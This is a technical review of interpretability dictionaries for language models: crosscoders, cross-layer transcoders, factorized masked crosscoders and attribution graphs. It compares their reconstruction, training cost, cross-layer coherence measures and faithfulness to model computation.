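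A feature can fade across layers without the model removing it. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 2 to the residual stream and nothing later changes it, while the typical length of the whole vector grows from 10 to 40. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations before training, so the feature's share would shrink from 0.2 to 0.05 even though its contribution stayed the same. Norms can also overstate how widely a feature spreads. Demou and colleagues found in 2026 that features with similar norms at many layers often depend on just one or two of those layers to activate.

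The directions are harder to explain by persistence alone, because a feature's direction would stay the same if layers only passed it along the residual stream. Some features did keep a steady direction for as long as they were strong. In others, the direction changed about as quickly as the norm faded, and one feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.

The pre/post-MLP crosscoder suggests how a feature's direction might change. Lindsey and colleagues looked more closely at one of its three groups of features, those present both before the MLP and in its output, taking features with 30% to 70% of their total norm on the output side. Each feature's directions on the two sides were weakly positively correlated on average, but the correlation varied a lot between features. So an MLP often responds to a feature by writing along a rather different direction.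 For example, if the feature starts as (1, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 0.5) whenever it is present, the stream afterwards contains (1, 0.5), which is about 27° from the original direction. On this reading, MLPs change the direction that represents many features but leave them otherwise essentially unchanged.

Some apparent drift may instead come from a crosscoder merging different concepts that occur on the same tokens, like "Paris" and "capital of France".

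Gradual build-up is also ambiguous, since the layers may contribute to a feature in parallel or one may amplify what another has produced. If a feature's norm rises from 0.5 at one layer to 1 at the next, a researcher could test this by removing the first layer's contribution. If the second layer still adds 0.5, the two work in parallel, but if it adds nothing, it was amplifying the first layer's output. Decoder norms can't settle the question, which Lindsey and colleagues say would need more research, ideally an analysis of the circuits involved.

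A crosscoder's lower loss at equal dictionary size is good evidence that features persist across layers, but much weaker evidence that layers compute them jointly, because a crosscoder also needs fewer features when later layers merely carry along what one layer computed.

### A less favorable result on open models

In 2026 Demou and colleagues compared standard crosscoders with single-layer SAEs on four small open models. Each crosscoder covered eight neighboring layers from the middle of the model and had 16,384 features. BatchTopK kept an average of 64 features active per token. The table gives the share of variance that the reconstructions left unexplained on new text.

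| Model | Single-layer SAEs | Standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.0% | 21.9% |

The crosscoder was worse on every model, and on Gemma 2 2B its squared error was more than twice that of the SAEs.

This result may not contradict the 2024 one. Demou and colleagues say that they used the same hyperparameters for the SAEs and the crosscoders, but they don't explain how they matched the total budgets. If each SAE also had 16,384 features with 64 active, the eight SAEs together had 131,072 features and could use 512 on a token, while the crosscoder could use only 64 to describe all eight layers. That would be a comparison at equal compute, where Lindsey and colleagues also found that crosscoders did worse. It would provide little evidence about comparisons at equal dictionary size or equal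 whole-model L0, where crosscoders had done better.

The results in the table also come from single training runs. The same paper includes a redesigned crosscoder that builds the weights for different layers from shared components. With no more weights than the standard crosscoder, it came close to the SAEs or beat them on unexplained variance. So at least part of the standard crosscoder's shortfall comes from how its weights are set up and trained, rather than from sharing features across layers.

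Shi and colleagues describe a similar disagreement over transcoders, which some researchers rank above SAEs trained on the same MLP and others rank below. They mention that researchers tend to tune the training recipe for their own method, which complicates the comparison. This could also affect the crosscoder results, since Lindsey and colleagues were introducing crosscoders and Demou and colleagues were proposing a replacement.

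### What training costs in practice

Most published figures for training compute are for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) estimates the compute needed to train CLTs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, assuming the hardware runs at 50% efficiency. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open training library and reports an actual run on Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model. The figures are in hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-center chip.

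| Source | Dictionary | Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | CLT (estimate) | Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | CLT (estimate) | Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |
| Draye and colleagues | CLT | Llama 3.2 1B | 1 million | 300 million | 136 |
| Demou and colleagues | redesigned crosscoder, 8 layers | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 500 million | 42 |

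Going from the 2B to the 9B model multiplies the estimated compute by 18. More features and more tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the rest comes from the larger model's longer vectors and additional layers. The hours also depend on the software, so they are an imprecise way to compare the architectures. Demou and colleagues' run had far fewer features than the Llama run but took almost a third as long.

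Part of the difference may come from sparse decoding. By a third of the way through training in the Llama run, fewer than 100 of about a million features were active on a token. At that stage, Draye and colleagues' library switches from multiplying by the full decoder matrices to looking up only the active features' directions. For a dictionary this wide, the lookup is faster once fewer than about 100 features are active.

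Crosscoders also require a lot of storage. Saving the activations for the Llama run would have taken about 20 terabytes, which compression reduced to about 4. The compression stores each number less precisely, and Draye and colleagues report that it introduced a 12.5% reconstruction error. A complete set of single-layer dictionaries also needs activations from every layer, but researchers can train the dictionaries one at a time and delete each layer's data afterward.

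Ameisen and colleagues think the extra compute is worthwhile for tracing computations. A CLT has as many encoder weights as a set of single-layer transcoders with the same number of features, and about $n/2$ times as many decoder weights, where $n$ is the number of layers. With equal training compute, the CLTs still did better on some measures and about as well on others, because they needed far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. This result is more favorable than the twofold penalty for acausal crosscoders, but the two comparisons use different baselines and measures. Ameisen and colleagues did not use sparse kernels, which they say could reduce the compute by a factor of up to $n/2$.

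### Open crosscoders

The largest open collection is Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on December 19. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes weakly causal crosscoders for all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The crosscoders have between about 64,000 and 1 million features, with a target L0 of 50 or 150. Each covers only four layers of the residual stream, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. In the 27B model these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, so the crosscoder could miss a feature that peaks and fades between two of them.

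CLTs that cover every layer exist only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page, which hosts part of the release, confirms this and lists the crosscoders for the base models. But according to the technical paper, every dictionary also has a version fine-tuned for the instruction-tuned model, which is trained to respond to users.

The limited coverage may be due to the number of decoder matrices, which in causal designs grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Four layers need only 10 matrices, while a 36-layer CLT needs 666.

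To shorten training, McDougall and colleagues started the crosscoders from single-layer SAEs they had already trained. Simply combining the SAEs produced many features from different layers that represented roughly the same concept, which is independent evidence of the redundancy that Lindsey and colleagues inferred from their loss curves. They therefore selected features starting from the earliest layer, and each time they chose one, they excluded the most similar features at later layers. They then trained the combined dictionary for 50,000 steps while gradually lowering its target L0. After training, the decoder directions were still fairly close to their starting points. McDougall and colleagues take this to mean that single-layer features are good approximations to what a crosscoder needs, but the directions may also have stayed close just because training started there.

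Google recommends the single-layer SAEs and transcoders to most users, unless they are doing "full circuit-style analysis". *Gemma Scope 2* does not report how the crosscoders' loss compares with that of the SAEs. However, the release includes SAEs for the same four layers, so anyone could compare four SAEs of 64,000 features each with a crosscoder of 256,000 features, both on single layers and on all four together.

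## Do crosscoder features really depend on several layers?

Decoder norms show which layers a crosscoder feature helps to reconstruct, but not which layers it needs in order to activate, because the encoder has its own weights. Demou and colleagues measured this dependence separately and found that a typical feature in a standard crosscoder writes to all of the crosscoder's layers but depends on only one or two of them. They conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features. The measurement is informative, but it does not support so strong a conclusion.

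### Two measures of spread

The first measure, norm coherence, uses only the decoder. For feature $i$ it is the sum of the feature's norms divided by the largest one:

$$c^{norm}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell \|W^\ell_{dec,i}\|}{\max_\ell \|W^\ell_{dec,i}\|}$$

The result is 1 if the feature writes to a single layer and equals the number of layers if all its norms are the same.

Functional coherence is about what the feature reads. Take a token's activations $a$ from all the layers, replace the vector from layer $\ell$ with zeros, and compute the feature's activation again. If $M_\ell(a)$ stands for the activations with that layer zeroed, the feature's dependence on layer $\ell$ is the average relative change:

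$$S^\ell_i = \text{average of } \left|\frac{f_i(a) - f_i(M_\ell(a))}{f_i(a) + \epsilon}\right|$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Functional coherence then combines the layers in the same way as norm coherence:

$$c^{func}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S^\ell_i}{\max_\ell S^\ell_i}$$

If a feature in an eight-layer crosscoder has equal decoder norms, its norm coherence is 8. If zeroing one layer removes 90% of the feature's activation and zeroing any of the other seven removes 10%, the dependences add up to 0.9 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.6, so its functional coherence is 1.6/0.9, or about 1.8. A feature that relies equally on two layers and ignores the other six would score 2. Features with scores near 2 can therefore be rather different, so "one or two layers" is a loose reading of those scores.

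The encoder adds up a contribution from each layer. On a single token, if all the contributions are positive and the feature stays active whichever layer is removed, functional coherence is the total contribution divided by the largest one. A score of 2 means that the largest contributor supplies half of the total.

### Why features write more widely than they read

Demou and colleagues computed functional coherence on 10 million tokens not used for training. For crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of a possible 8, while functional coherence averaged about 2.

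Some gap of this kind is expected. If a concept persists in the residual stream through all eight layers, the decoder has to write it at every layer to reconstruct the activations well. The encoder only has to detect the concept, and one layer may be enough for that.

By design, cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features read from one layer but can write to several. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports the fraction of each feature's decoder norm that goes to later layers in two open CLTs, one for Llama 3.2 1B and one for Gemma 2 2B. The fraction was generally above 0.8 for features whose encoder direction does not match that of any single neuron. Some features in late layers did closely match a neuron, and for these it was around 0.5. Although the fraction depends partly on position (a feature at the first of 16 layers with equal norms at every layer would score above 0.9),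 these features do write widely.

The same is true of weakly causal crosscoders. Lindsey and colleagues tested them and found the design promising for tracing computations, even though every feature would have a functional coherence of 1. A low score is a defect only if the crosscoder is meant to combine evidence from several layers.

The very even decoder norms may also be partly due to the training method. Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK on only eight neighboring layers, without a penalty on small norms. Lindsey and colleagues used that penalty, and their features peaked and faded across layers. The newer crosscoders are therefore not a direct test of the 2024 ones.

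### Shared components and missing layers

Demou and colleagues attribute the low functional coherence to two properties of standard crosscoders. A feature's weights at different layers are independent, and training never penalizes a feature for relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder ("factorized masked crosscoder"), changes both properties.

The factorization builds every feature's weights from a common stock of components. Let $E_{j,i,\ell}$ be the encoder weight that feature $i$ gives to entry $j$ of the vector from layer $\ell$. In the simpler of the two versions they tested, it is

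$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} D_{jr}\, U_{ir}\, V_{\ell r}$$

Component $r$ consists of a direction in activation space, given by $D_{jr}$, and a pattern over layers, given by $V_{\ell r}$. The number $U_{ir}$ is how much of component $r$ feature $i$ uses. If a component has the direction (1, 0) and the layer pattern (1, 1, 1), raising $U_{ir}$ strengthens the feature along that direction at all three layers, which would take three separate changes in a standard crosscoder. The decoder has its own components of the same form. The main version, called a tensor ring, replaces the three numbers in each product with matrices, which allows more varied layer patterns.

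At each training step, masking zeroes each layer of every token with probability $p$, and the dictionary still has to reconstruct all the layers. With the main setting of $p$ = 0.05 and eight layers, about a third of tokens lose at least one layer. A feature that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is missing.

Neither change raised functional coherence alone. On Pythia-410M the averages were roughly as follows.

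| Weights | No masking | Masking, $p$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each layer | 2 | 2 |
| Built from shared components | 2 | 4 |

Demou and colleagues explain that masking a standard crosscoder only adjusts the layers a feature already uses and cannot extend it to new ones. Shared components connect the layers, and masking pushes features to use that connection.

That seems slightly too strong, since training can change a standard feature's encoder weights at any layer, as long as the feature is active on the token. A more specific obstacle may be that a feature that reads one layer switches off when that layer is missing, and BatchTopK passes no training signal to features it has not selected. The feature then gets no training signal from the tokens on which it needed another layer. With shared components, its weights can still change on those tokens, because other active features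 use the same components.

More masking raised functional coherence further, to about 4.1 (only about half the maximum) at $p$ = 0.1, the highest value tried. The number of components hardly mattered. Cutting the fmxcoder's weights to an eighth without masking kept functional coherence between 1.5 and 2.1, although reconstruction got much worse.

The factorization is also less restrictive than its usual name, "low-rank", suggests. For GPT-2 Small, the simpler version has 5,866 components. A standard crosscoder feature has 768 encoder weights at each of eight layers, so 6,144 suitable components could reproduce any possible feature. The factorization therefore rules out very little at this size, and its benefits probably come mostly from how shared components change training. All the crosscoders used the same learning rate and schedule, which may not suit both designs equally well, so a standard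 crosscoder with better-chosen settings might close part of the gap.

### Reconstruction, and a baseline from another layer

On all four models, fmxcoders reconstructed activations better than standard crosscoders with the same number of weights. The table gives the mean squared error for the main version.

| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Fmxcoder, no masking | Fmxcoder, $p$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
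| GPT-2 Small | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 2.07 |

Without masking, the fmxcoder improves on the standard crosscoder by 29% to 50%, and masking reduces this improvement only slightly. The two kinds of crosscoder can be compared directly because all the dictionaries have 16,384 features and both kinds describe the same eight layers. On Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, the fmxcoder still has a higher error than the SAE, at 2.03 against 1.58.

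The SAE column is harder to interpret. Its figures are identical to those in *PolySAE*, an earlier paper from the same group (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an SAE whose decoder can multiply features together. For comparison, Koromilas and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs with the same number of features and the same BatchTopK setting, but only one per model, on a single layer. Demou and colleagues say they reproduced the SAE results with that paper's settings. The baseline therefore seems to be one SAE at one layer rather than the average of eight SAEs at the crosscoder's layers. For Gemma 2 2B, Koromilas and colleagues used layer 19, while the crosscoders cover layers 9 to 16.

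Mean squared error depends on the size of the activations, which changes from layer to layer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson and colleagues therefore used the share of variance left unexplained instead. The unmasked fmxcoder and the SAE differ less on this measure. On GPT-2 Small, the fmxcoder's squared error is 40% lower than the SAE's, but its unexplained share is only about 14% lower (6.4% against 7.4%). On Gemma 2 2B, its squared error is 28% higher, but the unexplained shares are close, at 13.7% and 13.0%.

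So squared errors exaggerate both the fmxcoder's advantage on GPT-2 Small and its deficit on Gemma 2 2B. Using shares removes the difference in scale, though some layers may still be harder to reconstruct than others. The same mismatch affects the standard crosscoder's deficit against SAEs on these models. A fair test would train eight SAEs on the crosscoder's layers and compare errors layer by layer.

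### Do features that read more layers mean more?

Demou and colleagues also argue that functional coherence separates meaningful features from superficial ones. Their examples come from the masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B. A feature active on US states and cities has a functional coherence of 6.9. Others with scores around 7 respond to verbs of advocacy, such as "lobbying" and "pleaded", or to supernatural beings. A feature for digits and another for closing brackets are at the bottom, with scores of 1.0. Norm coherence does not separate the two groups, since the digit feature scores 5.8 and the one for states and cities scores 6.7.

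These are extreme cases, so the researchers also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate features from each dictionary. They gave the model the tokens that most activated each feature, with up to two short passages of context. The model scored from 0 to 1 how much the tokens shared a meaning and, separately, how much they shared a surface pattern, such as punctuation or a word ending. The researchers counted a feature as semantic if its meaning score was above 0.7 and its surface score below 0.3, and as surface-level if its surface score was above 0.7 and its meaning score below 0.3. They left all other features out of the counts.

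| Model | Crosscoder: semantic | Crosscoder: surface | Masked fmxcoder: semantic | Masked fmxcoder: surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 | 2,948 | 2,045 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 3,184 | 1,324 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 8,693 | 1,195 | 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 6,624 | 3,319 | 4,153 |

The fmxcoder has 3 to 13 times as many semantic features as the standard crosscoder. On three of the models it also has more surface features, because more of its features fit one of the two categories. On GPT-2 Small, 49% of the fmxcoder's features fit a category, compared with 19% of the standard crosscoder's. The shift toward semantic features is clearest on Gemma 2 2B, where they make up 44% of the fmxcoder's labeled features, compared with 6% of the standard crosscoder's.

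The counts show that the whole redesign helps, but not that higher functional coherence is the reason. Testing that would require the same counts for an fmxcoder without masking, whose functional coherence is as low as a standard crosscoder's. Demou and colleagues do not give these counts, or any for SAEs. When they used single features as classifiers, the unmasked version did better than the masked one, which suggests that the factorization brings much of the benefit. They acknowledge that an inexpensive judge such as GPT-4o-mini is not always reliable at telling meaning from grammar.

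Surface patterns might also score low because they are easy to detect. An early layer can identify a digit from the token alone, for example, so other layers have little to add.

### What functional coherence leaves open

Functional coherence measures how evenly a feature depends on its layers, but not how strongly, because it divides by the largest dependence. A high score therefore doesn't imply robustness, the ability to keep working when a layer is missing. Suppose each of eight layers contributes 0.2 to a feature, for a total of 1.6. If the encoder's constant is zero, removing any one layer lowers the activation from 1.6 to 1.4, so every dependence is 0.125. If the constant is −1.5, the activation is only 0.1, and removing any one layer switches the feature off, so every dependence is 1. The functional coherence is 8 in both cases.

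A threshold can also give an uneven encoder the same score as an even one. If one layer contributes 1.0, the other seven contribute 0.2 each and the constant is −2.3, the activation is again 0.1. Removing any one layer switches the feature off, so the score is 8 although one layer contributes five times as much as any other. Publishing the largest dependence next to the functional coherence would reveal the fragile cases.

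Replacing a layer's activations with zeros creates another problem, because the model never produces an all-zero vector. Suppose a layer contributes 5 to a feature on every token, and a constant of −5 cancels this. Zeroing the layer switches the feature off, even though the layer carries no information about the concept. Replacing the activations with their average would avoid this. The size of the activations could also matter. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer before training, but Demou and colleagues do not mention this step in their appendix on training settings.

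The bigger problem for their conclusion is that layers are correlated. Lawson and colleagues found that the residual stream vectors of neighboring layers are similar, and more so in larger models. In the extreme case, two layers carry a concept with the same strength $t$. One encoder could read all of it from the first layer, while another could take half from each. Both give the activation $t$ on every token and so detect the concept equally well, but functional coherence is 1 for the first encoder and 2 for the second. An encoder that reads only one layer therefore doesn't show that the concept is present only in that layer. To check, a researcher could try to predict the feature's activation from each of the other layers alone.

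Masking pushes training towards the even split whether or not the language model spreads the concept more widely. Suppose eight layers carry the same strength $t$ and each is masked 5% of the time. A feature that reads one layer has an average squared error of $0.05t^2$. If it takes an eighth of its value from each layer instead, the error is about $0.0084t^2$, roughly six times smaller. So the rise in functional coherence from 2 to 4 shows that the training method works as intended, but it is weak evidence about how the language model organizes its concepts.

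The measure also cannot show whether several layers compute a feature together. Because the residual stream accumulates what earlier MLPs add, a feature that reads only a later layer can capture a jointly computed concept and still have a functional coherence of 1. The zeroing happens in the crosscoder's input, after the language model has finished computing, so later layers still contain whatever the zeroed layer passed on. Crosscoders trained on the MLPs' separate outputs would suit this question better, but Demou and colleagues tested only the residual stream. Shi and colleagues found no published bound on how many features several layers can represent together, so theory gives little guidance on how many to expect.

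The experiments cover models of up to about 2 billion parameters, with one dictionary size and one sparsity setting, and the main results come from one training run for each model and design. Chance is unlikely to explain the doubling of functional coherence, particularly since coherence rose steadily with the amount of masking, but it could explain small differences in reconstruction. Demou and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published replication or critique, and nobody appears to have measured functional coherence in a crosscoder that covers every layer of a model.

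## Can cross-layer features trace a model's computation?

To explain how a model reached an output, researchers need features that follow the order of its layers. Features in cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) do this, because each one reads from one layer and predicts MLP outputs only for that layer and later ones. When Lindsey and colleagues trained the first CLTs in 2024, they hoped for shorter explanations. If a layer 10 feature depends on something a layer 1 feature wrote, a researcher can trace it directly to layer 1, without passing through a copy of the layer 1 feature at each of the eight layers in between.

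In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues developed this idea into a full method for tracing computations. They trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The largest CLT for the research model averaged 88 active features per token with a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, compared with 235 features and about 21.7% for Haiku.

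### From dictionary to graph

A CLT predicts what the MLPs output, so Ameisen and colleagues used it to replace every MLP in the 18-layer model, leaving attention as it was. This replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than predicting ordinary text because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement depends heavily on the prompts and dictionaries. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using different transcoders and prompts.

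The replacement model is wrong half the time, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt they study. At every layer and token, they add an error term, the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's prediction. They also freeze the attention pattern, as Lindsey and colleagues had suggested, and freeze the numbers by which the model rescales its vectors. All of the corrected model's activations and outputs then match the original's exactly on that prompt.

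The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so a feature's input before the threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows, or edges, ending at the candidate next tokens. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had used essentially the same approach with single-layer transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

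For features $s$ and $t$ on the same token, leaving out paths through attention, the edge from $s$ to $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \leq \ell < \ell_t} W^{\ell_s \to \ell}_{dec,s} \cdot W^{\ell_t}_{enc,t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$, and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers that the two features read. The sum covers every layer that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads. If $s$ has an activation of 2 and the directions it writes at three such layers have dot products of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 with the encoder direction of $t$, the edge is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If other features contribute 0.5 and error terms contribute 0.3, the total input to $t$ is 2.0. Frozen attention adds paths that carry a feature's output from one token to another.

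Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then manually group features that have similar roles.

### An addition problem

One example is Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". Some features respond to the last digit of each number, and others to its approximate size. In the graph, the features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate a "6 plus 9" feature, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and one of them leads to features for sums near 92. The paths meet at features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95.

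The model needs an intermediate step, such as the "6 plus 9" feature in the graph, because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Suppose a feature is active on both 1+4 and 2+3. The same four contributions appear in 1+3 and 2+4, so the feature must also be active on at least one of those. A single feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

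Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in the real model. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as one would expect if it had added the 9 to itself. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, the model answered 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92. The test therefore supports the separation into two kinds of path better than it supports any exact account of the arithmetic.

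### What the interventions test

Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time across 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The effects had a Spearman correlation (a comparison of rankings) of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted.

Some of this agreement is built into the method, because an intervention changes a feature's output and, with attention frozen, that change reaches later features through fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct edges are therefore "nearly forced to be confirmed". Testing indirect effects is more informative. If the graph shows that feature A activates B and B activates C, a researcher can check whether suppressing A also lowers C's activation.

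In a broader test, they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original and compared the results. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. A graph may therefore predict effects reasonably well over the next few layers but poorly ten layers later.

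Freezing attention also leaves part of the computation out of the graph. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for the correct option but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which seems to have happened through attention. The graph also cannot show what produces an error term, because error terms have no incoming edges. For a disguised malware request, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the model's refusal features.

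### When a shortcut replaces a step

A more basic objection is that a feature writing directly to many later layers can skip steps that the model performs, even when the CLT reconstructs the activations perfectly. Lindsey and colleagues conceded in 2024 that the causal description from such features "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) misrepresenting a model's computation, using the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With single-layer transcoders, the graph contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The CLT collapses these into features at layer 1, which is helpful if the later layers only amplify the first. But in the single-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other. The CLT graph does not show this interaction,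 so it is wrong about the mechanism if the model itself works that way.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post that the ICML 2026 site also lists, demonstrates the problem in a network whose mechanism is known. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons:

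$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1; otherwise both are 0. The same holds for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer has one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It learned a lookup table in the first layer. Each of the four inputs whose answer is yes activated its own feature, which wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. On each of these inputs, the CLT uses one active feature, while a description that follows the network's own steps needs three (two for the intermediate values and one for the answer).

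The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues base theirs on the square root of the summed squared decoder norms, so extending a feature to another layer increases the penalty less than using a separate feature there. TopK doesn't penalize the extension at all. Penalizing the sum of the norms would remove the advantage of extending a feature, but it still wouldn't favor the faithful description over the shortcut. A commenter on the post who tried this penalty on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers.

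### What error terms and interventions can't rule out

Error terms make an attribution graph preserve the model's activations, but they would do the same for any dictionary, even one with random features, because they add whatever the dictionary misses. This makes them a weaker defence of attribution graphs than they seem. In the small network, the mechanism is wrong even though there is no error to add. The other usual defence is that interventions can test the graph's edges.

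Interventions are better evidence, but some would not reveal this mistake. Suppose a researcher suppresses the CLT feature that recognizes one of the "yes" inputs. The answer disappears, as the CLT graph predicts. But it would also disappear if the intervention removed only the feature's first-layer output, because the real second layer needs those intermediate values. The result fits both the one-step and the two-step account. Distinguishing them requires erasing the intermediate values between the two layers without changing the inputs. The post reports that breaking this connection breaks the network, whereas the CLT graph shows no dependence on it. In a large model, a researcher would have to suspect that a step was missing before trying this test.

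The evidence from real language models is weaker. In a CLT trained for the post on GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Similarly trained single-layer transcoders had roughly even numbers across layers. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's direct contributions to the output came from the first two layers, while those of single-layer transcoders were spread evenly. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would a CLT that works as intended, since it is supposed to assign a persistent feature to the layer where it first appears. The Gemma comparison is also less controlled because the two dictionaries came from different research groups.

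Gemma's recitation of the MIT software license is a more telling case. Single-layer transcoders found late-layer features that were active on varied prompts and changed the model's behaviour when the researchers adjusted them, but the CLT had no such features. One commenter objected that this one CLT may just have happened to miss a feature. The researchers argue in the post that the training loss encourages such misses, but a single case can't establish that.

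### Comparisons with single-layer transcoders

Single-layer transcoders can't write past the next layer's computation in this way, though they can also be unfaithful. Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on their measures of graph quality. For one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. For another, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the single-layer transcoders. This score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error terms. But the share of important nodes' inputs that didn't come from error terms was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

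Path length may explain most of the difference in replacement scores. If each step loses about a fifth of the influence to error terms, longer paths lose more in total. Keeping 0.80 of the influence at each step leaves about 0.60 after 2.3 steps, while keeping 0.78 leaves about 0.40 after 3.7 steps. The calculation is rough because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts. Still, it suggests that a shortcut would raise the replacement score just as much as legitimately merging duplicate features would.

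Other measures show smaller differences. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of interventions in the replacement models with those in the original model, and both kinds of transcoder matched the direction of the original effects about equally well. Single-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the intervention, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared the two in an image model. CLTs matched or slightly beat single-layer transcoders when MLP outputs were replaced only for the token used to classify the image, and the two performed similarly when the outputs were replaced for all tokens.

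In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the model's own weight matrices into simple parts instead of using substitute MLPs. Training requires that the parts an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination without harming the output, which makes lookup tables like those in the small network harder to learn. On a four-layer language model, this method gave a better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy than CLTs or single-layer transcoders with their standard training, but the advantage disappeared when all the methods had the same training objective. Combinations of removals chosen to do as much damage as possible can still harm the output, so this method doesn't guarantee a faithful account either.

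### Training each layer to predict the next

Sparse-to-sparse learning keeps a separate dictionary for each layer and trains each layer's features to predict the next layer's features. The description therefore includes every layer, and a researcher can follow a feature by looking for its strongest connections in the next layer. Kaneko and colleagues tested the method on eight models with 124 million to about 2 billion parameters. They retrained the competing methods in the same codebase, on the same text and with similar numbers of active features.

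The table averages their results over the eight models. Concentration is the share of a feature's connections to the next layer that goes to its five strongest targets. Output change is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the method replaces one layer's activations, where 0 means no change. The removal effect is how much further the output shifts when the most active features are removed. An end-to-end SAE is also trained to preserve the model's output.

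| Method | Concentration | Output change (lower is better) | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer transcoder | 0.29 | 0.077 | 0.122 |
| CLT | 0.34 | 0.068 | 0.154 |
| Crosscoder | 0.37 | 0.062 | 0.167 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.32 | 0.052 | 0.185 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.54 | 0.048 | 0.216 |

The largest advantage is in concentration, the measure closest to the training objective, but high concentration can mean little. In one of Kaneko and colleagues' controls, a dictionary with an unrestricted map from one layer's features to the next reached a concentration of 0.77 but predicted the next layer's feature scores no better than reusing the current layer's activations did.

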